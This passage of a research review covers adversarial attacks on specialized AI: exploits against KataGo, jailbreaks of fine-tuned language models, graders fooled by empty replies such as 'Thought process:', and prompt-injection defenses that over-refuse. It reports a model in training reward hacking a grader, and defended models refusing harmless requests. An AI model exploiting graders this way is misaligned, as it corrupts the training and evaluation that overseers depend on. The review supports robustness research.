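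Occasionally a group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The usual rules still apply, so an opponent who fills the ring's last liberty captures the whole ring, however large it is.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. It combines a neural network with search. From a board position, the network estimates which next moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. The program then tries promising moves and replies, runs the network on the resulting positions, and uses the results to correct its first estimates. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

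KataGo's network learned through *self-play*, in which the program played a huge number of games against itself and searched before every move. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggested moves came closer to the moves the search chose, and its predicted results came closer to the actual ones. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better examples for the next round of training.

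### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in November 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It trained against a copy of KataGo whose network stayed fixed. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has that much access.

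The attacking network started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would have lost every game to the finished program and learned little, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

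The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked premature passing and trained a new attacker, which found the weakness with rings.

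The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but it treats the ring as safe until the attacker captures it, which usually decides the game. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

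Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at that setting. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

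The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, a program that defeats professionals. Its success must therefore come from a specific flaw in KataGo.

People can also use the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and then played unaided against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won more than 90 percent of the games, and could win even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Without any practice against either program, the trained attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. An ordinary player of its strength would be expected to win practically none.

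This is unusually clear evidence that these programs can be exploited. The attacker needs only legal moves, KataGo loses the game because of its mistake, and a person can use the same trick against a program they have never had access to.

### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-made positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker, but after further training against that network, the attacker won 92 percent of games. Tseng and colleagues report this figure without a search setting. At 4,096 visits, their ring attacker won 65 percent of games against the network from December 2023.

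In February 2024 the developer added positions from this new attack to KataGo's training. The attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 percent against the network from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at the same setting.

The second defense, *iterated adversarial training*, alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. By the end, the defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games at moderate search settings. But the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

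A better test of the defense is an attacker that had no part in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained one from an early version of the original attacker, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation. It also used rings. It left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatened to cut the defender's ring at a weak joint. The defender could have captured some of those stones, but it repaired the joint instead, which filled the ring's last liberty.

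For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network with a transformer. The layers of a convolutional network mostly combine information from neighboring points, which might have made it hard for KataGo to recognize a ring stretching across the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78 percent even at 65,536 visits.

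The table gives the attackers' win rates in percent at different amounts of search by the defender. The third column gives the computation used to train the attacker as a percentage of that used to train the defender, including earlier versions of each. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computation used to train KataGo than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attacker's share appears as 10 percent instead of 14.

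| Defender | Attacker | Share of defender's computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97 | – |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Ring | 13% | – | 47 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Ring | 13% | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 6% | 91 | – | – |
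| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of training | New attacker | 5% | 81 | 4 | – |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78 |

The attacks took more computation than the small shares suggest. The new attacker in the second-to-last row needed the equivalent of 1,401 days on one V100 graphics processor, or nearly four years. The transformer's attacker used far more computation than its victim, mostly because the original attacker had already taken so much to train.

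Defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding it. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 processor-days and training the attackers 5,114. This could favor a defender who can keep changing the program, but in these experiments the attacker always trained last. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, but they did not test this.

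### A weakness without rings

One of the attacks in the table, the *gift attack*, does not use rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from a version of the original attacker that had not yet learned about rings. KataGo needlessly plays a move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the *superko* rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. This lets the attacker revive a group that had been effectively lost.

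KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. The gift also would not help KataGo if those rules did not exist. A likely explanation is that superko almost never changes which move is best, so a network can ignore it as a shortcut and still predict nearly every training game correctly.

After the developer added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the same attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. As with rings, a variant of the attack might still work.

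### How much thinking ahead helps

Every attacker in these experiments did worse when the defender searched more, but by very different amounts. When the nine-round defender's search rose from 512 to 4,096 visits, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent. Gift attacks also weakened quickly, perhaps because the loss follows within a few moves and a short search can reveal it. The larger-ring attack's win rate fell only from 75 to 56 percent when the defender searched 16 times as much.

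To judge whether such a drop is large, Tseng and colleagues also had each defender play a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. The defender soon gained an advantage over the copy as its own search increased. It needed more additional search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat the copy, even though the copy was a far better Go player. More search therefore compensates for some of the network's mistakes, but dealing with rings this way takes a lot of computation.

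The program also uses the network during its search, to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the capture that would save it.

### Why the network misjudges rings

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, KataGo's creator cites rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. One is for judging whether an empty point is a real eye or a false one, which the opponent can eventually force the player to fill. The point is usually a false eye if the opponent controls at least two of the four corners around it. But when a group forms a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can still keep it alive. Rings are rare in self-play games, so a network that applies the rule to them makes few serious mistakes during training.

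Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this inside the network. They compared its activity on a position with a ring and on a nearly identical one where a single stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same parts. The comparison suggests where the network handles rings, but not what those parts compute.

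The nine-round defender was trained on many games with rings and still failed on new variants, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the weakness. People find those variants similar, and amateurs can defend against all of them almost every time because they only need to capture the stones inside the ring. Wu says that a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while the network needs examples of many combinations of ring size, eyes, liberties and surrounding groups. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved.

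Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If both sides think a ring is safe, neither will try to capture it, and the mistake will not show up in their games. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program explores only a tiny part of the game. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, also mentions the dynamics of Go as a possible cause.

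The weakness can arise without self-play, however. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. They played each network against the original ring attacker 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker won 70.4 percent of games against the purely convolutional network, which had never learned from self-play, and 23.9 percent against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

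Human games probably contain few rings too, so the results fit the rarity of rings as an explanation better than self-play alone. They also suggest that a network's design affects how badly it misjudges rings, though using a transformer does not remove the problem. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defended networks also did well against the original attacker before losing to retrained ones.

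In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformers and announced that its main training would switch to them. These models are stronger and more efficient than KataGo's earlier ones, but given the result with the earlier transformer, greater strength alone is no reason to expect them to withstand a newly trained attacker.

### Whether specialization is to blame

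KataGo looks like a clear example of the danger of specialization. It plays only Go, and training made it extremely good at the game, but it loses to a strategy that almost never appears in normal play. The optimized forest was similarly vulnerable to sparks in unexpected places.

Go differs from the artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier had to be fragile, because a perfect Go player would never lose from a winning position, whatever its opponent did. Perfect play would be both strong and robust, so Tseng and colleagues hold that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. On this view, KataGo loses because it is still too far from perfect play in some positions, not because it has become too good at Go.

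A real network can still face a trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, because its size and training time are limited. The nine-round defender started as a copy of the original KataGo network, but it lost 66 percent of their games when both used 4,096 visits. The researchers had accepted some loss of ordinary strength in exchange for robustness. They had also simplified several of KataGo's training settings, so the loss may not come entirely from the games against attackers. The result applies to this particular defense, and better training might avoid the loss.

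KataGo did not start as a general-purpose system, so the closest evidence on whether specialization caused its weakness comes from earlier versions of it. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the 2022 network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a still earlier one. An attack that worked on the earliest version failed against the later ones. Further training seems to have replaced some weaknesses with others. This does not show that KataGo became easier to exploit as it improved. All these versions were Go specialists, so comparing them tests the effect of more training rather than narrower training.

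The ring attack also worked on the transformer, which is another reason to doubt that the vulnerability requires extreme optimization. Training the transformer took 563 processor-days, whereas Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the 2022 network took about 21,700.

These experiments don't show whether a broader system would do better. Humans are the only broad players in them, and they easily recognize the danger after learning about it. But humans differ from KataGo in much more than breadth, and an amateur who avoids the ring attack would still lose to KataGo in a normal game. A fair test would compare a Go specialist with a general system of similar playing strength and train a new attacker against each. The general system might be able to apply a written explanation of rings to new positions, which KataGo cannot do. But it could also have learned the same rules of thumb from the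 same kinds of games.

A program can also gain broader experience while learning only Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or with methods that maintain a population of different opponents. They also point to DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that learned by a method designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. Go programs trained in these ways would be as specialized as KataGo. If they withstood newly trained attackers, that would suggest that KataGo's weakness came from too little variety in training and not from learning a single game.

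## Comparisons of specialized models with the models they were made from

Unlike KataGo, most specialized language models were made from general-purpose models. Researchers can therefore run the same attack on a model before and after it is specialized, which is the most direct way to find out whether specialization created a weakness. The results depend on the kind of training. Fine-tuning for a field made some models easier to attack, though often only slightly. Training a model to grade answers made it harder to fool. Training models to resist prompt injection led them to rely on a new shortcut.

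### What a before-and-after comparison can show

If an attack works clearly more often on the specialized model than on its parent, the additional training made the model more vulnerable to that attack, but the narrowness of the new goal may not be the reason. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and almost any further training can weaken those refusals. A good study therefore also fine-tunes the same parent on a broad mix of ordinary instructions, though few studies do this. If that model becomes as vulnerable as the specialized one, the narrowness of the goal is not the cause.

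Jailbreak tests can show that specialization made a model more vulnerable without showing that it created a narrow dependency. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. A model that complies with more jailbreaks refuses less reliably, but it may not depend on any particular cue.

Most of the models in these comparisons have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and some were already old when researchers tested them, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

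### Fine-tuning for a field

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, on six sets of questions and answers. Three covered law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering, one contained ordinary instructions to provide a comparison with the specialized models, and two contained harmful requests with compliant answers. The researchers then tested three automated jailbreak attacks using about 80 harmful requests.

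The average attack success rate was 18.8 percent for the original model and 21.7 percent after training on either law or cybersecurity. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.2 points of the original. But the attack success rate also rose to 20.4 percent after training on ordinary instructions. Out of about 240 combinations of attack and request, about seven more succeeded against the legal model than against the original, and about four more succeeded against the model trained on ordinary instructions. The subject of the training could therefore explain only about three cases, which is too few to attribute to specialization. Training on harmful data had a far larger effect, raising the rate to 42.5 percent with one dataset and 61.7 percent with the other.

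Other tests also showed little effect. Without any jailbreak, the legal model and the ordinary sibling each complied with 17.5 percent of 400 harmful requests, and the original complied with 17.0 percent. When Pandey and colleagues repeated one attack on Qwen 2.5 7B, the legal and cybersecurity versions were slightly less vulnerable than the ordinary sibling.

They also looked for properties of the training data that predict vulnerability, and named the toxicity of the prompts as one likely cause. This is hard to establish with only six datasets, because the two harmful sets differ from the other four in several ways at once, including longer answers, and any of those differences would appear to predict the result.

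In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found larger effects in Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, starting from both *base* models, which had only learned to predict text, and *chat* models, which had also learned to follow instructions. They then tested the fine-tuned models on three unrelated language tasks, using text altered in ways that mostly preserved its meaning.

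Fine-tuning increased the accuracy lost to these alterations in 17 of 24 comparisons. The loss grew in all eight comparisons on judging sentiment but shrank in five of eight on recognizing duplicate questions. This measure is flawed because a model that is barely better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. The smaller base model lost 0.1 points on sentiment before fine-tuning and 34.5 points after training on mathematics. The training may have made it more fragile, or may have made it good enough at the task to have accuracy to lose. When the same researchers heavily compressed a Qwen model, its loss on duplicate questions fell from 63.4 points to almost zero, probably because the model had stopped working properly.

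In another test, the models were told to disregard morality and then had to say whether immoral actions, each described briefly, were wrong. The table gives the percentage they called "not wrong".

| Llama 2 model | Before fine-tuning | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 10.2 | 91.8 | 32.2 |
| 13 billion, base | 22.3 | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion, chat | 45.1 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
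| 13 billion, chat | 38.3 | 90.1 | 84.1 |

The rate rose in all eight comparisons, and most of the increases were large. These figures alone do not establish that the instruction caused the increases, because a model that called every action "not wrong" would score 100 percent with or without it. If the instruction did cause them, the fine-tuned models depended on it far more than their parents did. The chat models were already easier to mislead than the base models before any training on mathematics or programming. Asante and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' training to follow instructions, which is among the broadest kinds of training. Without a model fine-tuned from the same parent on ordinary data, nobody can tell how much of the further increase came from the narrow subject.

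The pattern was weaker in a newer model, Qwen-2.5 7B. Fine-tuning increased its accuracy loss in five of six comparisons, but the loss changed by more than about two points on only one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the loss grew from 23.7 points to 35.1 after fine-tuning on mathematics and to 30.3 after fine-tuning on programming.

### Small classifiers for Polish and for software

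Specialized models can also be the most robust in a test. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label Polish text as safe or unsafe. They tested the classifiers on 900 texts, then on the same texts with random typing errors, missing accents and similar damage. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed cases and false alarms.

The best classifier on the damaged texts was based on HerBERT, a small Polish language model. Its score fell only from 0.927 to 0.913. GPT-4.1, a much larger general model, fell from 0.827 to 0.506 when its prompt included definitions of the unsafe categories. GPT-4.1's larger drop was probably not caused by its being a general model, because GPT-4o-mini, also a general model, fell only from 0.859 to 0.803.

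HerBERT and GPT-4.1 are unrelated, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of specialization. The same study includes a before-and-after comparison of Llama Guard, a safety classifier that its developers had not designed for Polish. The last column of the table gives scores on a different collection, which Krasnodębska and colleagues translated from English. That collection includes responses to adversarial prompts.

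| Classifier | Polish test | Same test, damaged | Other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| Llama Guard, after Polish data | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.794 |
| Llama Guard, after Polish and translated data | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| HerBERT, Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.678 |
| HerBERT, Polish and translated data | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

Specializing Llama Guard in Polish improved its scores on both clean and damaged text, although the gap between the two widened slightly. This counts against the idea that specialization must reduce robustness. HerBERT tolerated typing errors well, but when it was trained only on the original Polish data, it was excellent on texts from the same source and did worse than the untuned Llama Guard on the other collection. The typing errors were random, so an attacker who searched for damaging changes could lower the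 scores further.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, searched for damaging changes to input texts. They fine-tuned four small classifiers, with 66 to 500 million parameters, on movie reviews, news articles and GitHub issues, which are reports and requests that users submit to software projects. For each text, they estimated which word most influenced the classifier, then asked another language model to remove or weaken that word without changing the text's meaning. An automatic check discarded edits that seemed to change the meaning or read unnaturally.

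On average, 4.63 percent of these edits passed the check and changed the classifier's answer. Inserting a distracting word did so 2.76 percent of the time. Deleting the most influential word from movie reviews changed one classifier's answer 17.57 percent of the time, but only 1.71 percent of the deletions both changed the answer and passed the check. Studies that skip the check can greatly exaggerate how brittle a model is.

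In some of the verified failures, the classifier clearly relied on a shortcut. Removing the word "bug" could make a classifier mislabel an issue that still described an error in detail. Removing the name of the news agency AFP from a headline about European stocks changed another classifier's answer. Someone writing an issue could easily exploit the first shortcut because they control the wording, though they may have little to gain.

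Even so, the average classifier did not depend heavily on a single word. Editing a randomly chosen word caused verified failures 3.91 percent of the time, not much less than editing the most influential one. Chen and Besenk did not test the models before fine-tuning, so their study shows the reliance but not its cause. The classifiers plausibly learned to rely on the agency names during fine-tuning, as other models did with arbitrary sentence patterns, but confirming this would require comparing them with their parent models.

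### Training for mathematical reasoning

Developers also specialize models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B this way on 500 competition problems, without tools. To test whether the model could recover from a bad start, they had another model write a first step containing one mistake for each of 100 test problems, then inserted that step as if Qwen had written it.

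Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on normal problems from 31 to 41 percent. When the model was given a flawed start, its accuracy went from 20 to 19 percent. That drop is one problem out of 100, and each score has a standard error of about four points, so it does not establish Amjith and colleagues' conclusion that the training made the model more susceptible to misleading reasoning.

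The trained model's improvement on normal problems does not appear to have carried over to problems with a flawed start, and the gap between the two conditions grew from 11 to 22 points. Whether this counts as a loss of robustness depends on whether robustness is measured by that gap or by the score on problems with a flawed start, which was about the same for the trained model and its parent. With only 100 problems, the larger gap could be partly due to chance.

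The researchers also trained a version on both normal problems and problems with flawed starts. It scored 41 percent on normal problems and 24 percent on those with flawed starts. This suggests that a model can learn to recover from mistakes without losing ordinary accuracy, but the error bars overlap here too. To exploit this weakness, an attacker would have to write the opening of the model's own answer, which takes much more access than putting text on a web page.

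### Training to grade answers

A *grader model*, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that evaluates the output of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that include ranking answers, filtering training data and checking the actions of agents. Developers can use a general model as a grader or fine-tune a specialist. Graders can also rely on shortcuts, such as favoring an answer because of its position in a list.

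In reinforcement learning, a grader can decide which answers earn a reward. It receives a question $q$, a reference answer $a^*$ and the response $o$ of the model in training, and outputs a verdict:

$$J(q, a^*, o) \in \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

A YES from the grader earns a reward of 1, and a NO earns 0. If the grader wrongly accepts some kind of response, training makes responses of that kind more common. The model in training therefore acts like an attacker, although no one intends an attack.

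Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such a failure by accident. A model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", in responses that shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The grader kept accepting them. It was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model not specialized for grading.

The researchers then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of graders on five sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of these responses that each grader accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and problem set. The last column measures agreement with human graders on real answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

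| Grader | Type | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | general | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | the same, with added empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| General-Verifier | trained to grade | 9.7 | 87.0 | 0.70 |

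Qwen2.5-7B performed better as a grader after it was trained specifically for grading. The training reduced the share of empty responses it accepted from 12.6 to 1.1 percent and brought its judgments of real answers closer to those of people. The labels in its training data came from Qwen2.5-72B, which is very easy to fool, so that weakness did not simply carry over to the model trained on its labels.

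Part of the improvement may come from the prompts, because the general models all received one standard prompt and each specialist received its own. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the share of responses it accepted on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6 percent to zero. The model may have been checking whether the reference answer fitted the question and giving too little weight to the response. The same change helped much less on open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

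General-Verifier shows that a specialized model can depend on very narrow inputs. On a set of olympiad problems, it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0 percent of the time and a blank space 50.5 percent of the time, but it accepted each of the other eight empty responses at most 5.7 percent of the time. An average over many inputs could easily hide this dependency. There is no matching result for its parent model, so it is unclear whether the weakness came from training the model to grade.

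To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the training questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announced a plan without carrying it out. They labeled these sentences NO and added them to the 160,000 original examples. The resulting grader, Master-RM-7B, rejected almost all empty responses, including ones not in the new data, and graded real answers about as well as before.

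The repaired grader withstood known attacks, but new ones are harder to withstand. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, then lost to new ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases that usually come near the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the result. A stronger test would be to train another model against the repaired grader for a long time and see whether that model finds a new way to earn undeserved rewards.

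### Training to resist prompt injection

Fine-tuning can also specialize a model for security by teaching it to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. The model can learn a shortcut if the attacks in the training data are too similar. For example, if every attack comes after the user's real request, the model can ignore all of them by ignoring whatever comes second, without learning to recognize an attack.

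In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by joining two harmless questions in one prompt. They compared two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with versions trained using the defense methods StruQ and SecAlign. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions each model refused to answer.

| Model | Defense | First question | Second question |
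|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The defended models answered the first question almost normally and often refused the second. For Llama 3 with StruQ, accuracy on the second question fell from 62 to 5 percent. In a follow-up test with five questions per prompt, a defended Mistral model increasingly failed to respond to the later ones. This is some of the best evidence that specialization can create a narrow dependency, because a question's position strongly affected the defended models' responses but had little effect on those of the models they were made from.

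Some of these refusals may be the defense working as intended. An injected instruction is often a second request that follows the first, and it is an attack because someone other than the user wrote it. A model that receives only the text cannot always identify the author. The refusals are clearly mistakes when the user asked both questions, but a model that always answered the second question would be easier to attack.

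Li and colleagues report that inserting one word common in attack data, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 percent, while comparable technical terms did not. An attacker could presumably put such words in a document to stop a defended assistant from processing it, which would disrupt the service without giving the attacker control over it. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by up to 40 percent on subjects missing from the defense data.

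*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) extends the criticism to agents and argues that defense training damages their ability to complete tasks, but its results are more mixed. One defended model failed the first step on 77 percent of tasks but still completed 80 percent of them, so it must have recovered from a failed first step on at least 57 percent of all tasks. Early failures are therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can complete a task. Meta's defended model lost only one percentage point of task completion.

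Meta's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that resisting prompt injection generally makes agents much less capable. How much capability an agent loses seems to depend on how developers train the defense and which examples they use. An obvious remedy for the position shortcut would be to add many prompts with a harmless second request and teach the model to answer both parts. Added examples largely fixed the grader's problem, but a grader can safely reject every empty answer. An agent has to distinguish a legitimate second request from an injected one that may look exactly the same.

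## Experiments on how far agents rely on their tools

An agent decides when to call a tool and how far to trust the result, and outsiders may be able to influence both decisions. Reinforcement learning can lead an agent to call a tool because of an irrelevant tag in the question. Agents often accept false tool results when they could have answered correctly on their own, but there is little evidence that specialized training causes this.

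### What the reward leaves open

The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. An attacker may sometimes be able to write these descriptions. The model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format, such as a search query between two markers. Software around the model detects the markers, runs the search and returns the results.

Developers often train agents by a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts each question several times, and each attempt typically earns a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then reinforces everything the agent wrote in the better attempts, including any tool calls. If the agent chooses tool $T$ for question $x$ with probability $\pi(T \mid x)$, and using no tool counts as one of the choices, its expected reward is

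$$P(R=1 \mid x) = \sum_{T} \pi(T \mid x)\, P(R=1 \mid x, T)$$

Suppose an agent solves an easy arithmetic problem 90 percent of the time whether or not it searches the web first. Its expected reward is 0.9 either way, so the reward doesn't discourage searching, and a habit of searching that the agent learned on other questions can persist.

### A tag that triggers a search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a habit could depend on an irrelevant tag. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematical problems, for which the agent could run Python code. In each training run, they added one tag to either all the factual questions or all the mathematical problems. One tag looked like the record number of an indexed web page, another was the word "REFERENCE", and a third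 was an instruction to put the final answer between answer markers. None of them indicated whether the question required a search.

The researchers then put the tag on mathematical problems and measured how much more often the agent searched than on the same problems without it:

$$\Delta_{\text{search}} = \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid x, \text{tag}) - \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid x)$$

The table gives the search rates in percent, with and without the tag, and the difference in percentage points.

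| Tag on the factual training questions | Hard problems (DeepMath) | School problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Web record number | 22.6, 2.7 (+19.9) | 40.1, 0.9 (+39.2) |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5, 1.8 (+7.7) | 21.3, 1.2 (+20.1) |
| Answer markers | 23.4, 1.7 (+21.7) | 9.5, 0.0 (+9.5) |

For agents trained on the same questions without a tag, the differences ranged from −0.3 to +1.8 points. Training on tagged questions therefore taught the agents to rely on the tag, much as fine-tuning taught language models to rely on arbitrary sentence patterns.

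A test that checks only final answers could easily miss the needless searches. The web record number made the agent search on 40 percent of the school problems, but its accuracy was 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without it. The answer markers did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4 percent to 81.6 percent. That drop is larger than the rise in searches, so the extra searches are unlikely to be its only cause. Anyone who writes the question can add a tag, but needless searches do little more than waste time and money unless the attacker also controls what the search returns.

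An imperfect link between answer markers and the tool can still increase searches. When 80 percent of the questions with markers were factual, the markers raised searches on hard problems by 11.7 points, but at 70 percent the effect disappeared. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but an accidental correlation would apparently have to be quite strong to have this effect.

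### Whether competence brings susceptibility

In the reverse experiment, Yang, Zhang and colleagues put tags associated with programming on the mathematical training problems, then tested whether those tags made the agent run Python on factual questions. Training with the tags had almost no effect. On questions like those in training, two of the tags changed the rate of Python use by less than one point. The third, a line that normally opens a Python script, raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised the rate by 4.1 points in an agent trained without the tag.

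The researchers attribute the difference to what the agent had learned. In a run without tags, training raised its accuracy on factual questions from about 25 to 55 percent but barely changed its accuracy on hard mathematical problems (58 percent before, 56 percent after). They conclude that agents form shortcuts only for tools they have learned to use well, and that improving agents may therefore make them more susceptible.

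They swapped the tags to test whether this explanation was enough or whether the tags' meaning also mattered. Programming tags on factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, and search tags on mathematical problems raised unneeded Python calls by at most 2.2 points. Only search tags on factual questions produced strong shortcuts, so a strong shortcut requires both learning to use a tool and a tag that suggests that tool.

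Testing whether competence is necessary would require an agent that had learned to use Python well from problems with programming tags, and this training setup did not produce one. The agent may also have used one tool more often than the other. If it seldom ran Python on the mathematical problems, it would have had little behavior to associate with a tag, however good it was at mathematics.

"Competence" is also a misleading name for the difference, because before training the model was much better at mathematics than at the factual questions and solved about 90 percent of the school problems. The factual questions stand out because training greatly improved the model's performance on them. The results fit a narrower claim, that a tag becomes linked to a behavior while training is strengthening that behavior. If so, a more capable agent is not necessarily more susceptible, since it may have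 less left to learn. Adding the tags only after an agent had learned to search would help to distinguish this explanation from one based on competence. An experiment with one small model, 30 training steps and one run per condition is a weak basis for a general rule about capability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues removed the shortcut by also rewarding the choice of tool. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call cost the agent 0.5 points of reward:

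$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

The tags then raised searches on mathematical problems by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems did not fall. But the judge was instructed to assess whether a competent model could answer without the tool, so it would reject almost every web search on a mathematical problem, and the agent may simply have learned never to search on them. The remedy would be harder to apply where the need for a search is less obvious, and the judge could have weaknesses, like the graders that accepted empty answers.

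### Decorative and unnecessary calls

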